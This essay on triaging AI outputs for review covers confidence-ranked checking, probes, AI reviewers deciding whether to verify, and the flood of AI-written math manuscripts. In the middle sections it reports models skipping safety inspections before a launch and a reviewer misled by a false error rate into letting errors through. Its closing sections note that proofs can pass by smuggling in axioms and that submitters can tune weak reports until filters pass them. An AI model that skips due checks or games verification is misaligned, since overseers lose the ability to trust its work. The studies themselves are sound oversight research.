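Triage does worst when the errors are in the answers that look safest. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three small open models on questions that required a calculation from real company filings. Each model answered every question once, then eight more times on every question it had got wrong and on a random sample of those it had got right. Wang weighted the results to represent all of each model's answers. When all eight repeats agreed with the first answer, it was still wrong 15 to 23% of the time, so unanimous votes need checking here too. For one model, Qwen3-8B, these unanimous errors made up more than 60% of all errors.

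Wang then calculated how many of Qwen's errors a reviewer would see by checking 20% of its answers:

| How the reviewer chooses 20% of answers | Share of errors among them | Answers still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 24% |
| Lowest self-assessment first | 37% | 19% |
| Lowest probe score first | 45% | 17% |

The last column assumes that the reviewer corrects every error in the answers they check. The self-assessment comes from asking the model whether its answer is true or false. The *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, even a perfect ranking would send the reviewer only 66% of the errors. The probe closes more than half the gap between random choice and that limit, but 17% of the answers are still wrong. At such a high error rate, the overseer needs more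 review time or a better model as well as a better ranking.

A probe needs training on answers already marked right or wrong, and it works only on a model whose internal activity the overseer can read. The probe also lost accuracy when Wang moved it from one set of financial questions to another.

A reviewer who checks only the least confident answers would miss confident errors of this kind, but an overseer can detect them with a small random spot check. If 15% of the unanimous answers are wrong, a random sample of 20 of them will contain at least one error 96% of the time.

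### Turning confidence into a checking order

Models also differ in how they use the confidence scale. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) had models guess who had written a text and state their confidence. Claude models tended to be underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right only 5% of the time. A confidence threshold chosen for one model could therefore be useless for another.

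Marked examples can correct the scale. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) used 100 of them to convert models' raw scores into estimated probabilities of being right, which determine whether a question goes to a larger model or a human expert. But 100 examples are too few to confirm a limit as strict as Ahuja's. Even if all 100 were right, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 audits with no errors.

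Even a well-calibrated confidence score covers only one part of Koopman's formula. The order of checking should also depend on the loss if an error is missed and the time it takes to find. One of Ahuja's tasks was to screen names against a reference list, where a missed match is a regulatory incident and a false match only creates extra work. Suppose the model is 99% sure that a name is not on the list, and a missed match would cost $50,000, so the expected loss is $500. If the model is only 80% sure of a fee, but a wrong fee would cost $500, the expected loss is $100. If both take equally long to check, the reviewer should start with the name, even though the model is more confident about it.

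When nearly all outputs are wrong, triage should find the few good answers rather than the few errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for scientific questions that no software can settle. The paper's filter rejects as many invalid solutions as possible before an expert sees them, while keeping the share of valid solutions it rejects below a set limit. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed solutions are valid, and a filter rejects 90% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones. On average, the filter leaves the expert 117 solutions to read instead of 1,000 and loses one of the 20 valid ones.

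## AI systems that must decide whether to pay for a check

The overseer can be an AI system. A reviewing agent may have to decide how many figures in a report to look up, and a coding agent may have to decide whether to run a test before handing over a program. To decide well, the agent must estimate the probability of error realistically, weigh it against the costs, and act on the result. Experiments from 2026 show that an AI system can fail at any one of these steps while doing the others well.

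### A reviewer that knows the error rate

Lijo tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, taken from quarterly reports too recent to be in the models' training data. A draft contained either no error or one that Lijo had planted, such as two transposed digits or a figure from the wrong company. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups were enough to check all nine figures. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error it let through as 600 minutes lost.

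A full check therefore took 27 minutes, which was better than no check if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. At 2%, the reviewer looked up nothing in about three-quarters of reviews, and wrote out the time comparison in every review with one lookup or none. At 5%, where skipping the check loses 30 minutes on average and a full check takes 27, the reviewer looked up every line in just over half of reviews. From 10% upwards, the reviewer did so in all of them. Across all rates, 96% of reviews had either no lookups or nine.

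The reviewer mostly ignored the options in between. In a separate test, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty drafts at each number. One lookup caught 32% of the errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would have. Three caught 48%, and nine caught them all. At those rates, the expected cost per draft in minutes is:

| Error rate | No lookups | One | Three | Nine |
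|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.0 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 27 |
| 5% | 30.0 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 27 |
| 10% | 60.0 | 43.8 | 40.2 | 27 |
| 30% | 180.0 | 125.4 | 102.6 | 27 |

One lookup is the best choice at error rates between about 1.6% and 5.9%, but it saves less than a minute at 2% and less than four minutes at 5%. So the reviewer lost little by checking either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two at close to the right error rate.

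### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, of which 12 (30%) contained an error. When he told it the true rate, it checked all of them and no error escaped. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 drafts, and 9 (22.5%) still had a wrong figure after review. Per draft, this saved about 21 minutes of checking but lost an average of 135 minutes to escaped errors, a net loss of nearly two hours.

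If the error rate had been 3%, skipping the check would have been almost the best choice. The average loss would have been 18 minutes with no check, 15 with one lookup and 27 with a full check. The reviewer's arithmetic was sensible, but the error rate it used was wrong. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed one.

Lijo repeated the test with the same 3% figure and added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then looked up nothing. Seven briefs (17.5%) still had a wrong figure.

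Even mild doubt should have changed the decision. Suppose the reviewer thought the 3% figure was probably right but allowed a 10% chance that the true rate was 30%. The expected rate would then be 5.7%, above the break-even rate of 4.5%. A full check would have been better than none if the chance of a 30% rate was anything above 5.6%. The warning gave the reviewer a reason to doubt the 3% figure but didn't include an alternative estimate.

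It may be safer to leave out a figure that nobody can vouch for. Lijo cites a study of AI code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading information about the code, rather than warning against it, restored the reviewer's ability to find flaws. In Lijo's own experiment, a reviewer that knew nothing about the drafter checked every line of all 20 drafts it received.

A full review can also be wasteful. The drafter, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so the reviewer found nothing. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. If the 140 briefs are independent, Haiku's error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At these stakes, the full review was not worth paying for. But an unnecessary full check takes 27 minutes, a much smaller loss than the false 3%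 figure caused.

The experiment consisted of 540 sessions with one reviewer model and one kind of brief. Most reviewers in actual use aren't told the price of every lookup and every error, so they may not show the same sharp switch near 4.5%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The reviewer caught 89% of figures copied from another company, which appeared twice in the draft, but only 44 to 67% of the other kinds. It is much more certain that the false error rate did damage, since the 95% confidence interval for the increase in escaped errors runs from 10 to 35 percentage points.

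An AI overseer can also learn from experience how often another agent is wrong. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), AI agents played repeated games in which a team escapes by combining the answers to four puzzles. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle, and an agent that submitted a wrong combination died. When one teammate was always right, four of the six models made 60 to 85% fewer checks than the same models did without memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made 1.3 checks per game with memory and 4.9 without.

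With memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash still made 5.7 checks per game, compared with 6.2 without it, but this didn't keep it safe. If no agent submitted an answer, the game eliminated one at random, and that penalty caused 99% of Gemini's eliminations in games with an unreliable teammate.

The models that learned responded to how failures were spaced, not just how many there were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate who had failed twice in a row, but 24% when the two failures were far apart, even though one of them was more recent. An overseer that weighs failures this way might check too little when errors are spread out.

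### Paying for safety evidence before a launch

Lijo's reviewer had to check someone else's work. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested whether models would pay for evidence about a launch they were responsible for. In the SAFE benchmark, the model plays a role such as a clinical director about to launch an AI triage assistant. The model can launch immediately, or it can read a safety report first and then halt the launch, go ahead, or go ahead with a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and a halted one earns nothing.

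The 900 scenarios combine five fields of work, four levels of severity, three probabilities that the report will reveal a problem, five inspection conditions and three ways of describing the evidence. In four of the inspection conditions, seeing the report costs 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. In the fifth, asking for the report may trigger a mandatory review and cancel the project. Each model responded to every scenario five times. When the report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.3%, GPT-5.5 68.4% and o3 48.3%.

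To see how often they should have inspected, suppose that a problem always makes the launch fail. If a problem has probability *p*, launching without looking is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* on average. Inspecting at a cost of *c*, and halting if there is a problem, is worth 100(1 − *p*) − *c*. Inspecting therefore gains 150*p* − *c*:

| Probability of a problem | Free | Cost 10 | Cost 30 | Cost 60 |
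|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 5 | −15 | −45 |
| 40% | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | 105 | 95 | 75 | 45 |

At a 10% risk, inspecting is worthwhile at costs of 0 and 10 but not at 30 or 60. At a 70% risk, it is worthwhile at every cost in the table, although at a cost of 60, cancelling without inspecting would be better still if SAFE allowed it. Across these four costs, the best inspection rate therefore rises by 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100%, as the risk rises from 10% to 70%. GPT-5.5's rate rose by only 14 points, from 60% to 74%. Sonnet's rose by 21 points and o3's by 13, while Opus nearly always inspected, even when the cost was too high for a 10% risk.

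This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because SAFE gives them no information about how often a problem leads to failure. With these payoffs, halting is better than launching with a known problem only if the problem causes failure more than 40% of the time. Tafveez counts halting as the right response only to medium- and high-severity problems. If only those problems matter, the best average inspection rate rises by 25 points instead of 50, and Sonnet's rate rose by not much less than 25.

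The models responded much more strongly to severity. Between negligible and high severity, o3's inspection rate rose from 15% to 89%, Sonnet's from 51% to 98%, and GPT-5.5's from 39% to almost 100%. Opus already inspected 85% of the time at negligible severity. Inspection rates should rise strongly with severity, but the rates at negligible severity are too high. According to the prompt for those scenarios, past problems were documentation mistakes that affected no users. A report on such a mistake gives no reason to halt the launch, so it isn't worth paying for. Inspection was free in at most a quarter of these scenarios, so Opus paid for most of its inspections there even though they could have no benefit.

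At high severity, the points alone don't justify spending 60 of them to look into a 10% risk. But the high-severity problem was an AI system that made more errors for a protected group. The points leave out the harm to those people, and a model could reasonably give it weight.

Cost also had a large effect. In a separate test on 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspection was free and they didn't have to fix any problem they found. When inspection cost 60 and they still didn't have to fix problems, Opus inspected 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Sonnet 32% and o3 18%. The risk of delaying or cancelling the project also deterred some models. When inspection was free but they had to fix any problem they found, o3 inspected only 40% of the time and Sonnet 90%, while the other two still always inspected.

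The models' explanations suggest more careful calculation than their choices do. A monitoring model classified 92 to 100% of their reasons for inspecting as expected-value reasoning, but that label covers any comparison of costs and benefits, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare. In a better test, Tafveez took cases where the models had skipped the inspection and raised only the probability of a problem, to 70%. At least 92% of Sonnet's explanations mentioned the change, but Sonnet switched to inspecting in only 30% of cases. GPT-5.5 switched in 19%, o3 in 9% and Opus in 66%.

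The models may have been right not to switch in some cases, because the problems they had skipped were mostly minor. Their response to a change of wording is harder to defend. When the prompt offered a report that might exist, rather than general background records, the models switched in 48 to 80% of selected cases, although the odds, the stakes and the price were the same.

All four models now have successors. In a later test with a stricter standard, Chu and Huang gave seven models complete rules and probabilities, so the best choice could be calculated exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all 74 decisions about whether to test a partner before a possible replacement. The other six models bought the needless tests described earlier. Claude Sonnet 5 bought 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash bought 26. In one case, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by an average of 0.046, and every model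 except Sol bought it.

Models also overlooked information that wasn't labelled as a check. In seven pairs of scenarios, an agent could learn how reliable a partner was. In one scenario of each pair, it could do this by paying for an audit, and in the other, by dividing the work so that the result revealed the partner's reliability. Sonnet 5 made the best first choice in all seven audit scenarios and in none of the seven where it had to divide the work.

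### When to verify and when to commit

SAFE and the benchmark by Chu and Huang both state the probabilities in the prompt, but in practice an agent usually has to estimate them. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) used one system to estimate the probabilities and a language model to decide what to do with them.

Their simplest task is a variant of Pandora's problem. Exactly one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can verify a box, which reveals whether the prize is inside, or commit to a box, which ends the game. Each verification multiplies the final reward by a discount factor *γ*, so with a factor of 0.8, each check reduces the remaining reward by a fifth. The agent may commit to a box it hasn't verified, which corresponds to using an unchecked output.

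With two boxes, let *p* be the probability that the prize is in the likelier one. Committing to that box is worth *p* on average. If the agent verifies it first, it will know where the prize is whatever the answer, and will collect the prize at its discounted value, *γ*. The agent should therefore commit without verifying when *p* is greater than the discount factor *γ*.

Ding and colleagues state the same rule for any number of boxes, but it can fail with three, because a check that finds nothing reveals where the prize is only when there are two boxes. Suppose the three boxes are equally likely to hold the prize and *γ* is 0.4. The agent's confidence in any box is one-third, which is below 0.4, so under the rule the agent should verify. The check has a one-in-three chance of finding the prize, and if it doesn't, the agent does best to guess between the other two boxes. This plan is worth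 0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 0.27, while committing immediately is worth 0.33. Verifying is better in this case only if *γ* is above 0.5.

The full algorithm in the paper's appendix handles this correctly. If *q* is the current probability of the likeliest box, the value of a set of boxes *S* is

*V*(*S*) = max{*q*, *γ*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*V*(*S* without that box)]}.

The first term is the value of committing, and the second is the value of verifying. A single remaining box is worth 1 because it must contain the prize. The algorithm works backwards from that case. Ding and colleagues scored the agent against this algorithm, so the shortcut in the text doesn't affect their results.

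Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can write out its reasoning before it acts, played 100 games with three boxes and a range of discount factors.

| What the agent had | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither probabilities nor written reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Both | 94% | 0.625 |
| Optimal policy | 100% | 0.649 |

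In one game, the boxes had probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and *γ* was 0.2. With the probabilities and reasoning, the agent committed to the 68% box at once, which was the best choice. With the probabilities but no reasoning, it verified the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then guessed the third, when a correct guess was worth only 0.04.

Without the probabilities, the agent mostly lacked information, so the rise from 23% to 94% doesn't show that it had reasoned badly. No agent can follow the optimal policy without knowing which box is most likely. If all the discount factors were equally common, a perfect reasoner that had to treat the boxes alike would earn about 0.50 on average, and the agent earned 0.476.

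### What better probabilities changed

In realistic tasks the gains were smaller. Ding and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 factual questions, which it could answer from memory or after retrieving a document. Retrieval multiplied the reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The model should retrieve when its chance of being right from memory is lower than its accuracy with a document times that factor. For example, if its accuracy with a document is 58% and the factor is 0.5, it should retrieve when its chance of being right from memory is below 29%.

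Ding and colleagues found an average gap of 62 percentage points between the model's stated confidence in answers recalled from memory and its actual accuracy, a measure known as the *expected calibration error*. They used questions with known answers to convert each stated confidence into a realistic probability, which cut the gap to 3 points. They then gave the agent the corrected figure with each question.

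| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Right answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Agent with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent with reasoning and corrected confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The agent without reasoning answered the most questions correctly but paid too much to do so. Reasoning raised the reward by 0.039, and the corrected confidence added 0.010. Total retrieval hardly changed, but the agent did more of it when it cost less.

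In a third task, the agent had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format. It could pay to test one feature of the format, such as the character that separates the columns, or run its code and see whether it worked. A small separate model learned to estimate the probabilities of different format features from clues in the file name. The model's best guess about a feature was right 67% of the time. The researchers had chosen the formats partly at random, so no one could have guessed much better.

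After training on this task, an agent without the probabilities always ran a test before first running its code, even when running the code was cheaper. An agent trained with the probabilities changed its approach as the prices changed, and earned an average reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the agent without them. The improvement was statistically significant only where running code cost no more than a test.

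When the researchers gave 95% confidence to wrong formats, the average reward fell to 0.20, lower than with no estimates at all. Giving every format the same probability left the reward at 0.25. This agrees with Lijo's result that a false error rate did more harm than no error rate.

These tests all used one small model on simple tasks. *CalVerT* (2026) supports the same approach for multi-step questions. Its agents received calibrated signals about how confident they should be and how well the evidence supported an answer. They balanced accuracy and cost better and took fewer redundant actions.

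### Knowing the odds and not acting on them

The AI systems in the three main experiments failed for different reasons. Lijo's reviewer did the arithmetic well but used a wrong probability. Ding and colleagues' agent had no usable probabilities until the researchers supplied them, and it could do the arithmetic only when allowed to reason. The models in SAFE were given the probabilities and cited them, but their choices followed them only loosely.

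Better estimates do little to fix that last kind of failure. Chu and Huang gave their models exact probabilities for a partner's reliability in 24 scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six but made five worse. Qwen3.8 27B improved eight and made none worse, but six of those improvements came from giving a valid answer where one response or the other had been unusable.

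Agents can also act against their own assessments. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small open models kept querying a source after reporting that its results were useless. Llama-3.1-8B's own reports favored answering immediately at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such points.

The opposite mistake is to act when no evidence could justify it. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether the price of an asset would rise, a question close to a coin toss. The models could give a forecast, search for more information or decline. Given only the question, they made a forecast 6.5% of the time. When they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators, they made one 54% of the time, although the probabilities they stated barely changed. In a follow-up test, an entirely invented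 panel had about the same effect as a real one. Four of the 12 models never made a forecast with any panel.

Asking for a judgement before the decision may help some models. When Aggarwal had the models first classify whether the question could be answered, they classified it as unanswerable 90% of the time, and then gave a forecast in only 0.4% of those cases. But most of the small models in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* almost never stopped to answer, even after stating five times in a row that the results were useless. When a rule enforced the stop, each further judgement of "useless" raised the chance of answering by 15 to 17 percentage points, whereas without the rule it lowered the chance slightly. For agents like these, an overseer could have the model estimate the probabilities and have ordinary software decide when to stop.

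## More manuscripts than readers

In the cases so far, the overseer chose how many outputs to request. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Mathematicians had not requested them, and there were far more pages than specialists could read. Anyone who wanted to build on a result first had to decide whether to trust it. Archives and software projects that accept work from strangers also receive more than they can read, and contributors adjust what they send to how much checking they expect.

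### Hours to write, weeks to read

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate that this cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

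The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each problem with progress cost between $1,100 and $11,000. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published two months earlier, would have cost only about $2,000, or about $200 each.

Reading the manuscripts is slower. One, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long. If an expert needed two 40-hour weeks for each manuscript, reading all 722 once would take about 30 years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, reading each one would cost $8,000.

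Poor writing made this worse. A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon found most of the papers hard to read, even for experts, and mentioned a reader who had got a clearer version of one by asking Claude. A single rewrite can save time for every later reader. If it saved ten specialists a day each, it would save two working weeks for perhaps a few dollars of computing. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases.

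### One sign error, three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they regard as normal for research at this level.

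These 17 known faults amount to 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the error rate could be much higher, because many of them had had few readers by then. If readers had studied a tenth of the manuscripts and found every fault in those, the rate would be about 24%. Most of the faults were repairable, so the share of false results would be lower.

An error in one manuscript can also invalidate others that rely on it. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The model's solution takes 62 pages and relies on two other new results from the same release. Suppose each of the three papers independently has a 95% chance of being sound. The solution then has an 86% chance of being right. If an expert reads the 62 pages and finds no errors, that chance rises only to 90%, because the other two papers are still unread.

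It therefore makes sense to start with papers that others build on. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function. If all four depend on it, an expert can guard all five papers against an error in it by reading just one. In this case, though, software had already checked the proof.

### What a Lean check settles

About 45% of the manuscripts included some code in Lean, a programming language where people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, notes that none of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code. Only eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had described answers to a set of research problems as hard to verify without expert review.

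Checking a formal proof by computer can save an enormous amount of reading time. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of code, which would take more than a hundred working years to read at a minute a line. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at it. The author ran it in a sealed-off part of a computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete files, but the computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

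A Lean proof must compile, but compiling doesn't show much by itself. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also recommends checking that the build includes the file with the main theorem and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an author could add one that assumes the result.

Software can handle most of this too. Comparator, a tool listed in Lean's package index, Reservoir, takes one file with a trusted statement and another with the proof. According to its documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish the trusted statement, use only permitted axioms and satisfy Lean's *kernel*, the core program that checks each step. The guarantee assumes that the kernel is correct, but Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a flaw that can let a false proof through. Comparator can therefore also run a second kernel, which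 is a useful extra check as long as the two have different bugs.

### What a person must still check

Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem in the paper. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns powers of positive whole numbers. The statement in the code is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

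That mistake would do little harm because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement true and easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a slip restricted the theorem to exponents that are both at least 3 and less than 3. No such exponent exists, so the statement would be trivially true and its proof would pass.

A proof can be correct but answer the wrong question. In an earlier study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind tried an AI system on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Experts graded 200 candidate solutions and judged 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those answered the question as Erdős had meant it, and eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature.

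The experts graded arguments written in ordinary language, without using Lean. A perfect proof checker would have rejected the 137 unsound candidates and left 63. The share that answered the intended question would have risen from 6.5% to 21%, and an expert would have had to read about five candidates to find one that did, instead of 15. That would have saved a lot of reading, but 50 of the 63 would still have answered the wrong question.

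How long it takes to check a statement depends on how many of the definitions it needs are already in Mathlib, a Lean library that human experts have checked. The table's figures for the zeta function come from Leech and colleagues, and those for the other two theorems come from Xena. The checking times are again calculated at one minute per line.

| Formal statement | Lines a person must trust or read | Reading time |
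|---|---|---|
| Zeta function (OpenAI's release) | 9 | 9 minutes |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom) | About 5,600 | 93 hours |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 | Over 167 hours |

The statement about the zeta function uses Mathlib's own definition, so an expert can check it quickly. The classification lists every basic building block of finite symmetry, and most of the definitions needed to state it are missing from Mathlib and come from an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition would probably have made the statement false, and then no proof could have passed. This reasoning does not rule out a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove.

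Mistakes in shared definitions can also spread to every later proof that uses them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large formalization effort but warn that a badly run one would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that Xena counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4.

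A reader who assumed that the Lean code proved the main theorem would therefore be wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose an expert can compare the two statements in half an hour for $50. By the break-even rule, the comparison is worthwhile if relying on a theorem that Lean hasn't checked would cost more than about $380.

Xena expects no failures among the remaining 252 but notes that people have not finished testing many of the papers. A random sample would give a quick indication. If 29 sampled statements all matched their papers, an overseer could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the rest were wrong.

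Even a perfect match shows only that the theorem is true. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects new results, some of them practical, if and when mathematicians understand the ideas in the papers. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) reported that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Mathematicians who want to use a new method elsewhere will still have to read the proof, and OpenAI plans to pay for workshops to help them. But they can read what interests them most without first worrying about whether it is correct.

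### How cheap writing fills the queue

OpenAI put its name on the manuscripts and withdrew the faulty ones within a day. Most places that accept submissions receive them from thousands of people who have less to lose if their work is wrong.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1, 2026. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed the cap alongside the OpenAI release. arXiv called the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

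Money attracts weak submissions too. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. The project used to pay a *bug bounty*, a reward for reporting a security flaw. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that payments would stop at the end of January to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports. The project had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019. More than 15% of reports used to be valid, but the share fell below 5% in 2025.

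The average reward was at least $1,150, so even a report with a 5% chance of being valid was worth about $57 to its sender. Few people would spend a day writing one for that, but many would spend five minutes prompting a chatbot.

An example shows why the fall mattered so much. Suppose a valid report is worth $1,000 to the project after paying any reward, and reading a report costs $100. Reading pays only if more than 10% of reports are valid. At 15%, the project gains an average of $50 per report it reads, and at 5% it loses $50. If it can't tell valid reports from invalid ones without reading them, it now does best to read none. In Weitzman's problem, the reservation value of a report has fallen from $333 to −$50.

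To see where the bad reports come from, suppose the reward for a valid report is $500 and each report takes $40 worth of work. Experienced submitters, whose reports have a 15% chance of being valid, expect $75 per report, so they submit and send 100 reports. Others have only a 2% chance and expect $10, so they send none. If AI then cuts the work to $5 per report, the others start submitting too and send 400 reports.

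The project receives 500 reports instead of 100. The number of valid ones rises from 15 to 23, but their share falls from 15% to 4.6%. Reading everything gained $5,000 before, and now it would lose $27,000. If the project reads nothing, it loses the 15 valid reports it used to get, even though the people who sent them are as good as before.

### Quotas, filters, reputations and deposits

A project in this position has several ways to make reading worthwhile again. The table applies them to the same 500 reports.

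| Remedy | Reports read | Valid reports found | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 500 | 23 | −$27,000 |
| Read nothing | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Limit of two reports each, few heavy senders | 140 | 15.8 | $1,800 |
| Read only submitters with a good record | 100 | 15 | $5,000 |
| $50 deposit, lost on failure | 100 | 15 | $9,250 |
| Software that rejects 90% of invalid reports | 71 | 23 | $15,430 |

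The third row applies if 20 people sent all 400 weak reports and the experienced submitters sent one each. A limit of two per person then removes 360 weak reports and no others. If 400 different people sent the weak reports, the limit would remove none, and reading would still lose money.

This may partly explain why submissions to arXiv kept growing. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), in *Times Higher Education*, reports 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September. Under the cap of two papers a month, as few as 21,076 people could have sent that many. The total might have been higher without the cap, so the increase doesn't show that the cap had no effect. The cap also applies to good work. A single submitter with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need 30 years to post them.

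The software in the last row costs $1 a report and never rejects a valid one. It does best here because it also finds the eight valid reports that the weaker submitters sent. Much less accurate software would still be enough, since reading is worth the money once the software rejects about 58% of the invalid reports. Lean does this in mathematics, if submitters write the formal proof themselves. For a security flaw, a project could ask for a short program that triggers the flaw and run it automatically. But the false pass rate may rise as submitters learn what the software accepts and use AI to revise bad reports until they pass.

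Reading reports only from people with a good record is easy to arrange, but it shuts out newcomers, who can't earn a record if nobody reads their reports. In this example, reading a newcomer's report loses $80 on average, so a project might read a few at random and treat the loss as the cost of finding new contributors.

A deposit makes submitters use what they know about their own work. With a reward of *R* and a deposit of *D*, which the submitter gets back if the report is valid, a submitter with a chance *p* of success gains *pR* and loses (1 − *p*)*D* on average. Submitting is worthwhile only if

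*p* > *D*/(*R* + *D*).

With a reward of $500 and a deposit of $50, a submitter needs a 9.1% chance of success to break even. The $5 of work raises that to 10%, which happens to be the project's own break-even point. The weaker submitters leave, and the project keeps $4,250 in deposits from the experienced ones whose reports fail.

A deposit that is too large also drives away good submitters. At $100, the threshold including the work is 17.5%, so the experienced submitters would leave. They would also leave at $50 if they expected the project to mistakenly reject more than a third of valid reports. Some couldn't pay, and others might object to putting down money to do a project a favour. A deposit also won't deter people who wrongly think their reports are good, although it would cover about half the cost of reading them.

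Nobody pays authors for their arXiv papers. A publication may help their careers, but arXiv can only guess what that is worth to them, so it would have trouble setting the right deposit.

To fix this, Stenberg stopped paying for reports. This removes the financial incentive to send weak reports, but also the incentive to send strong ones. A project that would otherwise stop reading reports altogether has little to lose by doing this. If enough people who know the program well still report flaws, the share of valid reports can rise above the break-even point again.

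### Random reading and random audits

Submitters, unlike factory parts, respond to the chance of inspection, so random checks can improve the work itself.

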